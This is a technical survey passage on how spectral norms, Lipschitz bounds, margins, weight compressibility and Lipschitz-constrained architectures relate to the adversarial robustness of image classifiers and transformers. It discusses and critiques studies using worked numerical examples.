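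For networks trained on clean data, low sharpness can indicate which images have large margins, and SAM can improve robustness to perturbations of around 1/255. Neither finding shows that measured sharpness can rank separately trained networks by robustness. A fair test would first rescale each network's scores to a common average margin, which doesn't change its predictions. It would then compare the remaining differences in sharpness with accuracy under AutoAttack, using a perturbation limit small enough to keep accuracy well above zero.

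## Spectral norms, Lipschitz bounds and the singular values of trained weights

The weights of a trained network limit how far any change to the input can move its scores. Consider a layer that computes relu(Wz + b), and two inputs to it that differ by d. The bias b cancels, so after the linear step the two differ by Wd, whose length is at most ‖W‖·‖d‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the same limit holds for the layer's output. Repeating the argument for each of L layers gives

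Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, so a change of length 0.1 in the picture moves the scores by at most 0.9.

Other components also contribute factors to the Lipschitz bound. The GELU activation function, common in transformers, has slopes of up to about 1.13 according to Luo and colleagues, so twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by about 4.3. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the branch's constant. Eight such blocks, each with a branch constant of 1, give a bound of 256. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of its inputs. A bound for attention can therefore cover only a limited set of inputs.

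### Computing a spectral norm

Computing the singular values of a large weight matrix exactly is slow, so most studies estimate the spectral norm with power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, computes Wv and rescales it to length 1, then multiplies by the transpose Wᵀ and rescales again to get a new v. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), starting from v = (1, 0), the first estimate is 0.5. After one round, v is (0.243, 0.970) and the estimate is 2.1179, while the true value is 2.1180.

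Luo and colleagues give the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, so convergence is slow when these are close. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, because the matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than σ₁. A certificate based on too few rounds may therefore overstate the network's robustness.

Convolutional layers apply a small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the picture. Some studies reshape the kernel into a matrix and use that matrix's norm in place of the convolution's norm. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, note that the two norms are not the same. For example, the kernel (1, 1), which adds each pixel to its neighbour, has a reshaped norm of 1.41, but the convolution doubles every value in a uniform picture.

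Liang and Huang derive an exact formula for a convolution's ℓ∞ norm, the most it can stretch an input as measured in ℓ∞. The formula adds up the absolute values of the kernel's entries for each output channel and takes the largest sum. A hundred evaluations on their largest kernel took 0.018 seconds, compared with 255 seconds for power iteration on the spectral norm. They treat the two norms as interchangeable, but the norms can differ by a factor of up to the square root of the layer's size, which is 181 for a layer with 32,768 inputs and outputs. Even rotating a two-pixel picture by 45 degrees has a spectral norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1.41.

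### Why the product is loose

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives the right constant if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. In the earlier pair of layers that undo each other, the first layer, diag(2, 0.5), doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer, diag(0.5, 2), does the opposite. The directions they stretch most are perpendicular, so m such pairs have a bound of 4ᵐ but a true constant of 1.

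In 2018, Virmaux and Scaman proposed a correction that measures this alignment between successive layers and allows for the units that ReLU switches off. In the form given by Luo and colleagues, it lowers the bound for the pair from 4 to 3. If the directions in successive wide layers were random, the bound would fall by a factor of about π at each junction, or roughly 30,000 over ten layers, but trained layers are not random. If Lowell and Kastner are right that successive layers align during training, a network's true sensitivity can rise while the product of its norms stays the same.

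Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Other methods give tighter bounds but need much more computation, for example by turning the problem into a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices.

The product also depends on randomness in training. The spectral norm is a convex function of the weights, so random changes raise it on average. If independent noise moves each diagonal entry of diag(1, 1) up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the norm is 1.1 three times out of four and 0.9 otherwise, an average of 1.05. In Luo and colleagues' model of SGD, mini-batch noise raises the bound in this way throughout training. Noisier labels lower the bound in the same model because they weaken the part of the gradient that makes the weights grow, so a low bound can reflect poor labels.

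### Margins and the scale of the scores

A Lipschitz constant becomes a guarantee only when combined with a margin. Suppose the correct class leads another by m. If an attack changes the two scores by a and b, the lead changes by a − b, which is at most √2 times the length of the whole change in the scores. That length is at most L times the length of the input change δ, so the answer cannot change while

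‖δ‖ < m / (√2 × L).

For an ℓ∞ limit, with L also measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the factor √2 becomes 2. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.354. But if ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product bound is 1,024 and the guaranteed radius falls to 0.0014, far below the leaderboard's limit of 0.5.

Rescaling the scores multiplies the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius does not change. Comparing two networks' Lipschitz constants without their margins therefore partly compares the scales of their scores.

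Like sharpness, the product of spectral norms can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function. For example, in a network of two identity layers with a ReLU between them, multiplying the weights into one hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 raises the product from 1 to 10.

Small weights can nevertheless accompany greater robustness. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) studied a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. An earlier study had reported a 99% error rate on this task under the fast gradient sign method when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. Galloway and colleagues trained the classifier with weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector, and set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the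 average 7. The error rate under attack fell to 59%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%.

As they point out, shrinking a linear classifier's weights by a constant factor leaves its decision boundary unchanged, so the weights' small norm can't explain the improvement, but their direction can. The ℓ∞ distance from an image to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noisy weights around the edge of the image add to that sum without helping to tell the digits apart. The starting weights alone reduced the error under attack to about 60%. Weight decay from a random start reduced it to 64%, apparently by turning the weights towards a similar direction.

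### Robust networks with large layer norms

Liang and Huang describe the reasoning behind attempts to make networks robust by reducing their layer norms. Large layer norms are supposed to produce a large global Lipschitz constant, which is supposed to produce large local constants near the data. The output would then change sharply around each image, so a small perturbation could flip the answer. They argue that the first two steps, from layer norms to the global constant and from the global constant to the local ones, are invalid.

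They counter the first step by proving that the norms of all the layers can be arbitrarily large while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, suppose a network has one unit per layer, with the first layer computing h = relu(Kx) and the second computing relu(−K·h). Since h is never negative, the second layer always outputs zero, however large K is.

They argue against the second step by proving that a perfectly robust classifier can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, provided that pictures of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, where ε is the perturbation limit. Suppose one class lies below x = −1, the other lies above x = 1, and an attacker can move an input by 0.5. A classifier can output −1 up to x = −0.001, rise steeply to 1 at x = 0.001 and stay there. Its slope reaches 1,000, but no attack reaches the steep part. The margin guarantee still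 holds, but it covers much smaller perturbations than the classifier can withstand, because it uses the slope from a region that contains no pictures.

The proof shows that such networks exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Liang and Huang also argue that enforcing a small global Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy, since no function with a constant of 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. This example is about regression. A classifier could fit 1/(4x) instead and make the same decisions with an adjusted threshold, although the change in scale may affect training with cross-entropy.

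Liang and Huang introduced norm decay, which adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the training loss. Only the weights in the row or column with the largest sum affect the norm, and the penalty pushes each of them towards zero by a fixed amount. That row or column can change after any step, so the method averages these pushes over time. They compared norm decay with weight decay and with singular value clipping, which reduces any singular value above a ceiling to that ceiling.

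They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack. At ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy was essentially zero with every regulariser, so they used 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent without regularisation, with the strongest setting of each method, and with two milder settings.

| | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
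| No regularisation | 60.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻² | 56.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Singular values clipped at 0.5 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | 56.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² | 56.9 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 23.2 |
| Singular values clipped at 1.5 | 54.1 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻⁴ | 60.8 | 38.9 | 37.6 | 27.9 |

All 16 networks with the strongest regularisation were less robust than their unregularised counterparts, by between 1.8 and 17 points. The paper describes the loss as "slightly" lower robustness, which is too mild for the upper end of this range. Milder settings sometimes helped. The best was clipping at 1.5 in ResNet-18, which raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%. That result doesn't fit the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that Liang and Huang see in the table.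 Each setting has only a single figure, so differences of one or two points are hard to tell from chance.

They suggest that regularisation restricts the weights so much that the network can stay accurate only by becoming less smooth locally, but they do not measure local smoothness. The regularisers may instead have shrunk the network's margins more than they reduced its true sensitivity. Layer norms alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

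Liang and Huang then compared ordinary networks with networks trained by three kinds of adversarial training. The layers of the robust networks had similar or larger ℓ∞ norms, and the norms were clearly larger in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. This is strong evidence against layer norms as a general predictor. Adversarially trained networks are so much more robust than ordinary ones that even a crude predictor should separate the two groups, yet layer norms would rank some of these networks in the wrong order. The result is weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, because the comparison leaves out alignment and margins. ResNets and SENets also normally contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signal after a convolution, so the convolution's norm alone does not determine how much the layer stretches its input.

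### A case for smaller bounds

Some studies have found smaller Lipschitz bounds in networks that appeared more robust. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, trained convolutional DenseNets with either cross-entropy or squared error. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost equal, at 93.3% and 93.1% respectively, but the Lipschitz bounds of the convolutional layers were up to three times smaller with squared error. Under a 40-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 (about 10/255), accuracy was 5.0% with cross-entropy and 70.7% with squared error.

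The second figure is too high to be believable. It exceeds the 61.6% that Crawford and colleagues measured at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet50, although Saito and Roy used no adversarial training. In their own tests at a limit of 0.1, PGD left the squared-error network with 60.8% accuracy, but another iterative attack left it with only 24.0%. Both attacks reduced the cross-entropy network to about 4% at that limit. PGD therefore missed many adversarial examples on the squared-error network, probably because of gradient masking.

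The results at the smallest limit, 0.01, are also inconclusive. The more successful of those two attacks left accuracy at 80.7% for squared error and 75.1% for cross-entropy, but it moved each pixel by 0.05 per step, five times the limit, so it could only jump between the extremes of the permitted range. In Crawford and colleagues' test, an ordinary network kept less than 4% accuracy at a similar limit.

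Saito and Roy also tested a network that outputs a secret code for each class instead of class probabilities. A standard attack aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded on 36.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and a version adapted to the codes succeeded on 85.9%. Their comparison of Lipschitz bounds did not include this network, but its measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used.

The smaller bounds also have a simpler explanation. With squared error, raising the scores does little to reduce the loss once the class probabilities are close to their targets, whereas with cross-entropy it continues to reduce the loss. A network trained with cross-entropy would then have both larger weights and larger margins, but Saito and Roy report the bounds without the margins.

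### Local Lipschitz constants

Liang and Huang reconcile their results with the theory by arguing that robustness depends on the local Lipschitz constant around each image, not the global one. For example, f(x) = x + relu(100x − 100) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 101 above it, so its global constant is 101. An attacker who can move an input at 0 by at most 0.5 can't reach the steep part, so the local constant around that input is 1.

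A small local Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness when the margin is large enough, but a network can be robust without one. For example, adding a ripple of height 0.01 and slope 1,000 to the scores raises the local constant to about 1,000 but changes no decisions if the margin is 2. A decision changes only if the margin keeps falling until it reaches zero, so a local constant can still greatly overstate how vulnerable a network is.

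Luo and colleagues review several ways to estimate local Lipschitz constants. A margin's constant within a region is the largest length of its gradient there. Length means the ordinary Euclidean length for attacks with an ℓ2 limit, and the sum of the gradient's absolute entries for attacks with an ℓ∞ limit. CLEVER, a method from 2018, computes the gradient at random points near the image, fits a probability distribution to the largest values found, and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the constant. It works on large networks but provides no guarantee.

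If a steep region takes up one part in 10,000 of the space around a picture, 1,000 random points miss it about 90% of the time, and the distribution is then fitted without any data from that region. An attack that follows gradients may still find it. Gradient masking causes an even worse error. The network that rounds its input to a few coarse levels has a gradient of zero at almost every sampled point, so its estimated constant is zero. But its output jumps at each rounding threshold, so the true constant near a threshold is infinite.

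Fast-Lip avoids sampling by calculating the range of inputs that each ReLU unit can receive within the permitted region. Some units are always on, others are always off, and only the rest leave the gradient uncertain. In the example above, if x stays within 0.5 of zero, the input to the ReLU stays between −150 and −50, so the unit is always off and the slope must be 1. If x can move by 1.5, the input ranges from −250 to 50, and the method can only bound the slope between 1 and 101. LipMIP treats the on–off states as variables in an integer program and finds the exact Lipschitz constant, but only for small networks.

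Croce and colleagues found that estimated local Lipschitz constants track robust accuracy on their leaderboard, which supports the local view. But the more accurately a local constant describes a network's weaknesses, the less computation it tends to save compared with attacking the network directly, as their PGD-based search illustrates.

### Condition number and stable rank

The spectral norm uses only the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the total size of a matrix. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, describes how the largest singular value compares with the rest. It equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal, and it approaches 1 when one of them dominates. The table compares three matrices with 100 singular values each and the same Frobenius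 norm of 10.

| Singular values | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 of 5, 99 of 0.87 | 5.00 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 50 of 1.41, 50 of 0.001 | 1.41 | 50 | 1,414 |

The third matrix has by far the largest condition number, but its maximum stretch is much smaller than the second's. Its condition number is large because it shrinks vectors nearly to zero along half of its singular directions, and an attacker can't use those directions to amplify a perturbation. Stable rank, by contrast, does determine the maximum stretch once the Frobenius norm is known, since the spectral norm is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank.

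The condition number matters if the picture lies in a direction that the layer shrinks. For example, the layer diag(2, 0.5) has a condition number of 4. If the picture lies along the second coordinate and the perturbation along the first, a perturbation that is a tenth of the picture's length before the layer is four tenths of it afterwards. The condition number is the largest factor by which a layer can increase this ratio. But a later layer can undo the distortion, as diag(0.5, 2) does here, so the product of condition numbers across layers can be an overestimate, like the product of norms.

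Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, cite two studies that connect the condition number to robustness. According to their summary, Savostianova and colleagues (2023) found that training with low-rank matrices can increase local Lipschitz constants, and Feng and colleagues (2025) found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness but extreme sparsity makes the matrices ill-conditioned and the networks fragile again.

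### Compressible networks

A network is compressible if removing most of its parts changes the weights very little. Barsbey and colleagues study two forms of compressibility. In spectral compressibility, a few singular values of a layer dominate the others, so a low-rank matrix can replace the layer's weight matrix. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, keeping only the largest preserves 80% of their sum. In neuron compressibility, a few rows of the weight matrix dominate, so most neurons can be removed.

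They explain that this could harm robustness by concentrating a layer's total size in a few directions, which an attacker can exploit. If a matrix has rank k, its spectral norm is at least its Frobenius norm divided by √k, so reducing the rank from 400 to 4 without changing the Frobenius norm raises this minimum tenfold. For neurons, the relevant measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If the absolute weights in each of four rows sum to 1, the ℓ∞ norm is 1. Moving most of the weight into one row, so that the sums are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, raises the norm to 3.4.

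Their theorem gives an upper bound instead. Let ε be the share of the sum of the singular values that lies outside the k largest, and let β be the relative gap between the largest and the k-th. Then for a matrix with h rows and h columns

‖W‖ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × Frobenius norm.

With h = 400, k = 100, ε = 0.1 and β = 0, the theorem limits the spectral norm to at most 0.18 times the Frobenius norm. For a matrix of rank 1, the two norms are equal, but the formula gives an upper bound of 20 times the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so the theorem adds nothing for the most compressible matrices. The lower bound on the spectral norm from the rank supports the proposed mechanism better.

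Barsbey and colleagues combine the layer bounds into a bound on the whole network, with a correction for alignment between layers. For two-class problems, this bound limits how much an attack can raise the loss. In networks with two hidden layers trained at different ranks, it had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss. This is a strong result for a quantity computed from weights, but it comes from one small architecture in which rank was deliberately varied. The rise in loss also depends on the scale of the scores, so the correlation is weaker evidence about how many answers change.

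They tested the mechanism directly in a network with 400 hidden units trained on MNIST. They held the Frobenius norm of the first layer fixed and penalized the sum of the singular values, which concentrated the spectrum. As the penalty increased, the network tolerated more low-rank compression, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed the hidden representation by a larger fraction of its length, as the explanation predicts.

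The pattern held on CIFAR-10 in fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, under an attack that adjusts its own step size. For networks trained without adversarial examples, Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the usual perturbation limits, or 2/255 for ℓ∞ attacks, to reduce the floor effect. More compressible networks kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy under attack, so their lower robustness was not just a result of lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks were still less robust than the others. The same was true when Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10.

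Another experiment compared the effects of concentration and overall size. Increasing either one made ordinary attacks more successful, but only concentration made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many pictures. This fits the idea that a few dominant directions are weak points for every input. The effect of size needs a different explanation. In a ReLU network without biases, enlarging every layer rescales the scores but changes no decisions, so larger weights must have affected robustness by changing how the networks trained.

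Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks, one with a penalty that made it compressible and one without. The compressible network never matched the other network's original robust accuracy, but it kept more of its robustness as the researchers removed more filters. When they also penalised differences among the norms of each layer's largest filters and used each layer's compressibility to decide how much to remove from it, the network kept more clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

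If dominant directions make networks less robust, clipping the largest singular values should also help. In Liang and Huang's experiments, clipping at 1.5 raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points in ResNet-18 but lowered it by 6.1 points in VGG-11, 5.8 in RegNetX and 0.5 in SENet-18. Clipping changes the overall magnitude of a layer's weights as well as the shape of its spectrum. Barsbey and colleagues held magnitude fixed in their fully connected networks and used a penalty that ignores scale in ResNet-18, which may explain why their results are more consistent. The spectrum's shape has therefore predicted robustness most clearly in experiments designed to vary little else.

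## Networks constrained to be stable

Researchers can also limit in advance how much a network amplifies changes to its input, instead of measuring the amplification after training. This lets them test the link to robustness by changing the amplification directly. It also makes the margin guarantee more useful, because an ordinary margin is enough to certify robustness when the network's design keeps the Lipschitz constant small.

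### Penalties, projections and caps

The mildest approach adds a penalty to training. Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same proportion at each step, while the spectral penalty that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017 shrinks only the largest. Neither by itself limits how large the singular values can grow, because the gradient can increase them faster than the penalty shrinks them.

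Stricter methods change the matrix after each training step. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides the matrix by its spectral norm. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead push all the singular values towards 1, making the matrix nearly orthogonal. They replace each singular value x with (1 + β)x − βx³. With β = 0.5, repeating this turns a value of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

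Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared these methods with two of their own. Spectral capping quickly approximates singular value clipping, and the "spectral hammer" resets only the largest singular value to the chosen ceiling. The table shows what each method ideally does to a matrix with singular values 3, 1.5 and 0.5, using a ceiling of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1.

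| Method | Singular values after one application |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.7, 1.35, 0.45 |
| Spectral penalty | 2.7, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.17 |
| Orthogonal projection | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral capping | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 1.5, 0.5 |

Spectral normalisation keeps the singular values within the limit, but it also shrinks the smallest one, which was already within it. The spectral hammer leaves the second singular value above the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds when several values grow at once.

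In practice, these methods rely on approximations. In Newhouse and colleagues' largest runs, normalisation used only two rounds of power iteration, and the weight norms exceeded the ceiling by about 10%. An excess of 10% in each of 20 layers would multiply the network's bound by 6.7, so a certificate has to use the actual norms rather than the ceiling.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) had an early success combining spectral normalisation with adversarial training in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. They used AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10. Normalisation raised test accuracy under attack by 9 points when the network was trained with a one-step attack, 11 with an iterative attack, and 4 with a method that penalises the size of the perturbation instead of limiting it.

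Their theory concerns the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. For ordinary training, the bound on this gap grows with the product of the squared spectral norms and the sum of the layers' stable ranks. For one-step attacks it has a further factor,

(1 + (ε/κ) × P × Q)²,

where κ is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient, P is the product of the spectral norms and Q adds up the running products (the first norm, the first two multiplied, and so on). With three layers and ε/κ = 1, the factor is 16 if every norm is 1 and 12,769 if every norm is 2. Large norms therefore loosen the bound much more under attack than on clean images.

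Liang and Huang found that strong norm constraints made ordinarily trained networks less robust. The two results are compatible because adversarial training already enlarges the margins around the training images, and the constraint may help mainly by extending that robustness to new images.

### Layers that cannot amplify

Some layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every setting of their weights, so they need no correction after training. Orthogonal layers are the best-known kind. One way to build them is to start with a skew-symmetric matrix A, which changes sign when transposed. Its matrix exponential and its Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), are both orthogonal. For A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the Cayley transform is a rotation by 90 degrees and the exponential is a rotation by about 57 degrees.

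Skew Orthogonal Convolutions approximate the exponential with a finite series. In the example, the first three terms stretch every vector by 12%, so a certificate needs either enough terms or an allowance for the error.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found another construction by treating a layer as a step of gradient descent on its input. If f is a convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant M, the step x − h∇f(x) never moves two inputs further apart, provided h is at most 2/M. This is the stability threshold of gradient descent again, with the signal inside the network in place of the weights. For a suitable f it gives the layer

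x − (2/‖W‖²) × Wᵀrelu(Wx + b).

With a single input, W = 3 and b = 0, the layer leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns a positive x into −x. Its slope is always 1 or −1 for any non-zero W. Meunier and colleagues call this a convex potential layer. Unlike an orthogonal matrix, it can bring some inputs closer together.

Stacking such layers gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 cannot change the predicted class if its score leads the next class's by more than 0.71, and checking this takes one pass through the network. The main alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of each picture. Meunier and colleagues point out that smoothing often needs hundreds of passes, that its certificates hold only with high probability, and that the largest radius it can certify shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows.

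A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't restrict which decisions a network can make, since rescaling the scores is enough to reach it. Accuracy falls because constraining every layer rules out networks whose layers compensate for one another, such as diag(2, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 2), and because small scores interfere with training. With two classes and a lead of 1, the correct class gets a probability of only 73%, so cross-entropy training keeps adjusting the network on pictures it already classifies correctly. Multiplying the final scores by a fixed factor reduces this second problem, but the certificate has to include the same factor.

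### Muon and two networks of equal accuracy

Whether a ceiling on the weights is easy to maintain depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, adjusts each update so that all its singular values are about equal. The spectral norm of an update is then at most the learning rate η. With weight decay of strength λ, one step can raise a weight matrix's norm from ‖W‖ to at most

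(1 − λη)‖W‖ + η.

This bound is below ‖W‖ whenever ‖W‖ exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a norm of 12 falls to at most 11.996 and a norm of 10 cannot rise. Ordinary weight decay therefore keeps the norm from exceeding 1/λ here, provided it starts below that value. AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, gives no such guarantee because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates.

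Newhouse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to capping. Their "soft cap" replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³, then replaces y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a value of 0.2 hardly changes, while 1 falls to 0.97 and 1.5 falls to 1.32. They choose α at each step so that the cap cancels the largest increase Muon's update could have caused.

In about 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. Of the methods tested with Muon, normalisation and two versions of capping came within 1% of the accuracy of plain weight decay on CIFAR-10 and had lower Lipschitz bounds, so a moderate constraint barely reduced accuracy at this scale.

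They then attacked two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%. One was trained with Muon and the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the other was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly as the ℓ2 limit on the perturbations grew, and it needed larger ones before it failed. Its average probability for the correct class started lower and declined gradually, while the AdamW network's started higher and dropped sharply.

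These bounds compare root-mean-square sizes, which divide a vector's length by the square root of its number of entries. For 3,072 inputs and ten scores, dividing the bounds by 17.5 converts them to ordinary ℓ2 length, giving 0.87 and 435. To certify an ℓ2 change of 0.5, measured in the units of the network's inputs, a picture needs a lead of 0.61 in the first network and 307 in the second, and only the first looks achievable.

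The comparison supports a link between the bound and robustness, and gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Inflated confidence can hide gradients from an attack, but that would have made the AdamW network look more robust. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, which differ in optimiser and learning rate as well as in the constraint. Their bounds differ by a factor of 500, so the result is little evidence that the bound can rank networks with similar bounds. The clean accuracy of 45% is about half that of a standard convolutional network.

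### The bound for a larger transformer

Newhouse and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers, which meant replacing every part without a finite Lipschitz constant. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled attention, and divided the GELU activation by its steepest slope. They also replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average, which keeps the bound at 1 if the block's own constant is 1.

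They trained networks with 145 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in internet text. The table gives results for several upper limits on the weight norms.

| Weight-norm ceiling | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Training tokens (billions) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard design | none | 39.4 | 0.7 | 148,480 |
| None, modified design | none | diverged | 0.7 | – |
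| 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 0.7 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 2.8 | 160 |

Matching the standard network required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. The bound compounds across layers because attention becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow. The calculation assumes that every layer enlarges the next layer's inputs as much as its weights allow. With 24 residual connections, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means an average factor of 10¹¹ per connection.

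In practice, the network stays far below this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, roughly a thousandth of the standard network's. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted the next character with 60% accuracy while keeping its Lipschitz bound below 2, so the difficulty comes from depth and scale, not from transformers as such.

The constraint stabilised training, since the modified design diverged without it. But the network with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ also trained stably, and a bound that large cannot certify robustness to any realistic perturbation. A limit on the weights can therefore keep training stable without guaranteeing robustness. Newhouse and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on the transformers, so the networks' actual sensitivity is unknown.

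### Why smooth fitting takes more parameters

Some of the drawbacks of stability may be unavoidable. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness", under which a network needs on the order of nd parameters to smoothly fit n noisy training examples with d inputs each. Without smoothness, about n parameters can be enough.

The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. A function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs from such a distribution, with typical deviations of about L/√d, where d is the input dimension. Any one smooth function therefore has a very small chance, roughly e^(−nd/L²), of fitting a fixed share of the random label noise on n examples. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means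 that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the proof does not specify the constants and the relevant d may be the number of directions in which real images vary. If that number were 30, nd would be 1.5 million.

A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and the constant of its scores depends on their scale. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law by using a quantity without these problems. Their "class stability" is the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. If a classifier fits its training data better than the best achievable error on new data allows, then with high probability its class stability is at most about

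constant × √(p/(nd)),

once p is well above n. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles this ceiling. With p close to n, the ceiling falls to about 1/√d, and von Berg and colleagues conclude that any classifier of that size that fits the data must be unstable.

The theorem sets an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that larger networks will be robust. Class stability also counts wrong answers as well as right ones. A classifier that gives every picture the same label has unlimited stability but is useless, so the measure needs to be read together with clean accuracy.

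They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, and fully connected ones on MNIST, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They estimated class stability by increasing the size of an attack until the network's prediction changed. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Standard weight norms followed test accuracy much less closely.

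The ratio of the average margin to an estimated Lipschitz constant also rose with width in the CIFAR-10 fully connected networks. This ratio is a lower bound on class stability, and computing it requires no attack. Its agreement with the attack-based estimate is evidence for combining margins with Lipschitz bounds rather than using norms alone. But the comparison covers only a few widths of one kind of network, and width could affect both quantities separately.

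Smoothness has a further limit when the labels are noisy. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study the gap between the loss under attack on training data and on new data. For squared error, let R be the clean training loss, L the Lipschitz constant, ρ the attacker's ℓ2 limit and σ² the part of the loss that comes from noise. They show that

gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

An attack can raise each training error by at most Lρ, which gives the second term, and no predictor can achieve a loss below σ² on new data. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training loss under attack is at most 0.04, but the loss on new data is at least 0.25. A smooth network that has fitted the noise therefore looks much more robust on its training data than it is. With L = 5, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative.

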